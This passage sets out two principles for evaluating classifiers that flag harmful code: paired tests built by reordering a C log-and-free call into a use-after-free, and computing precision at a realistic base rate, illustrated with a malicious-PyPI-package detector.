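4. **Edits that change behavior but keep the tokens.** In C, `log_text(buffer); free(buffer);` uses some memory and then releases it. Reversing the two statements creates a flaw, because the program then uses memory it has already released. The words are the same, so a word-count model must give both versions the same verdict. Count a pair as correct only if the classifier gets both versions right. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and flagging everything on none.
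5. **Precision at the real base rate.** If b is the share of harmful items in use, precision is recall × b / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)). IntelGuard's precision was 99.5% on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign PyPI packages. With the same error rates and one malicious package in 1,000, it would be about 16%.
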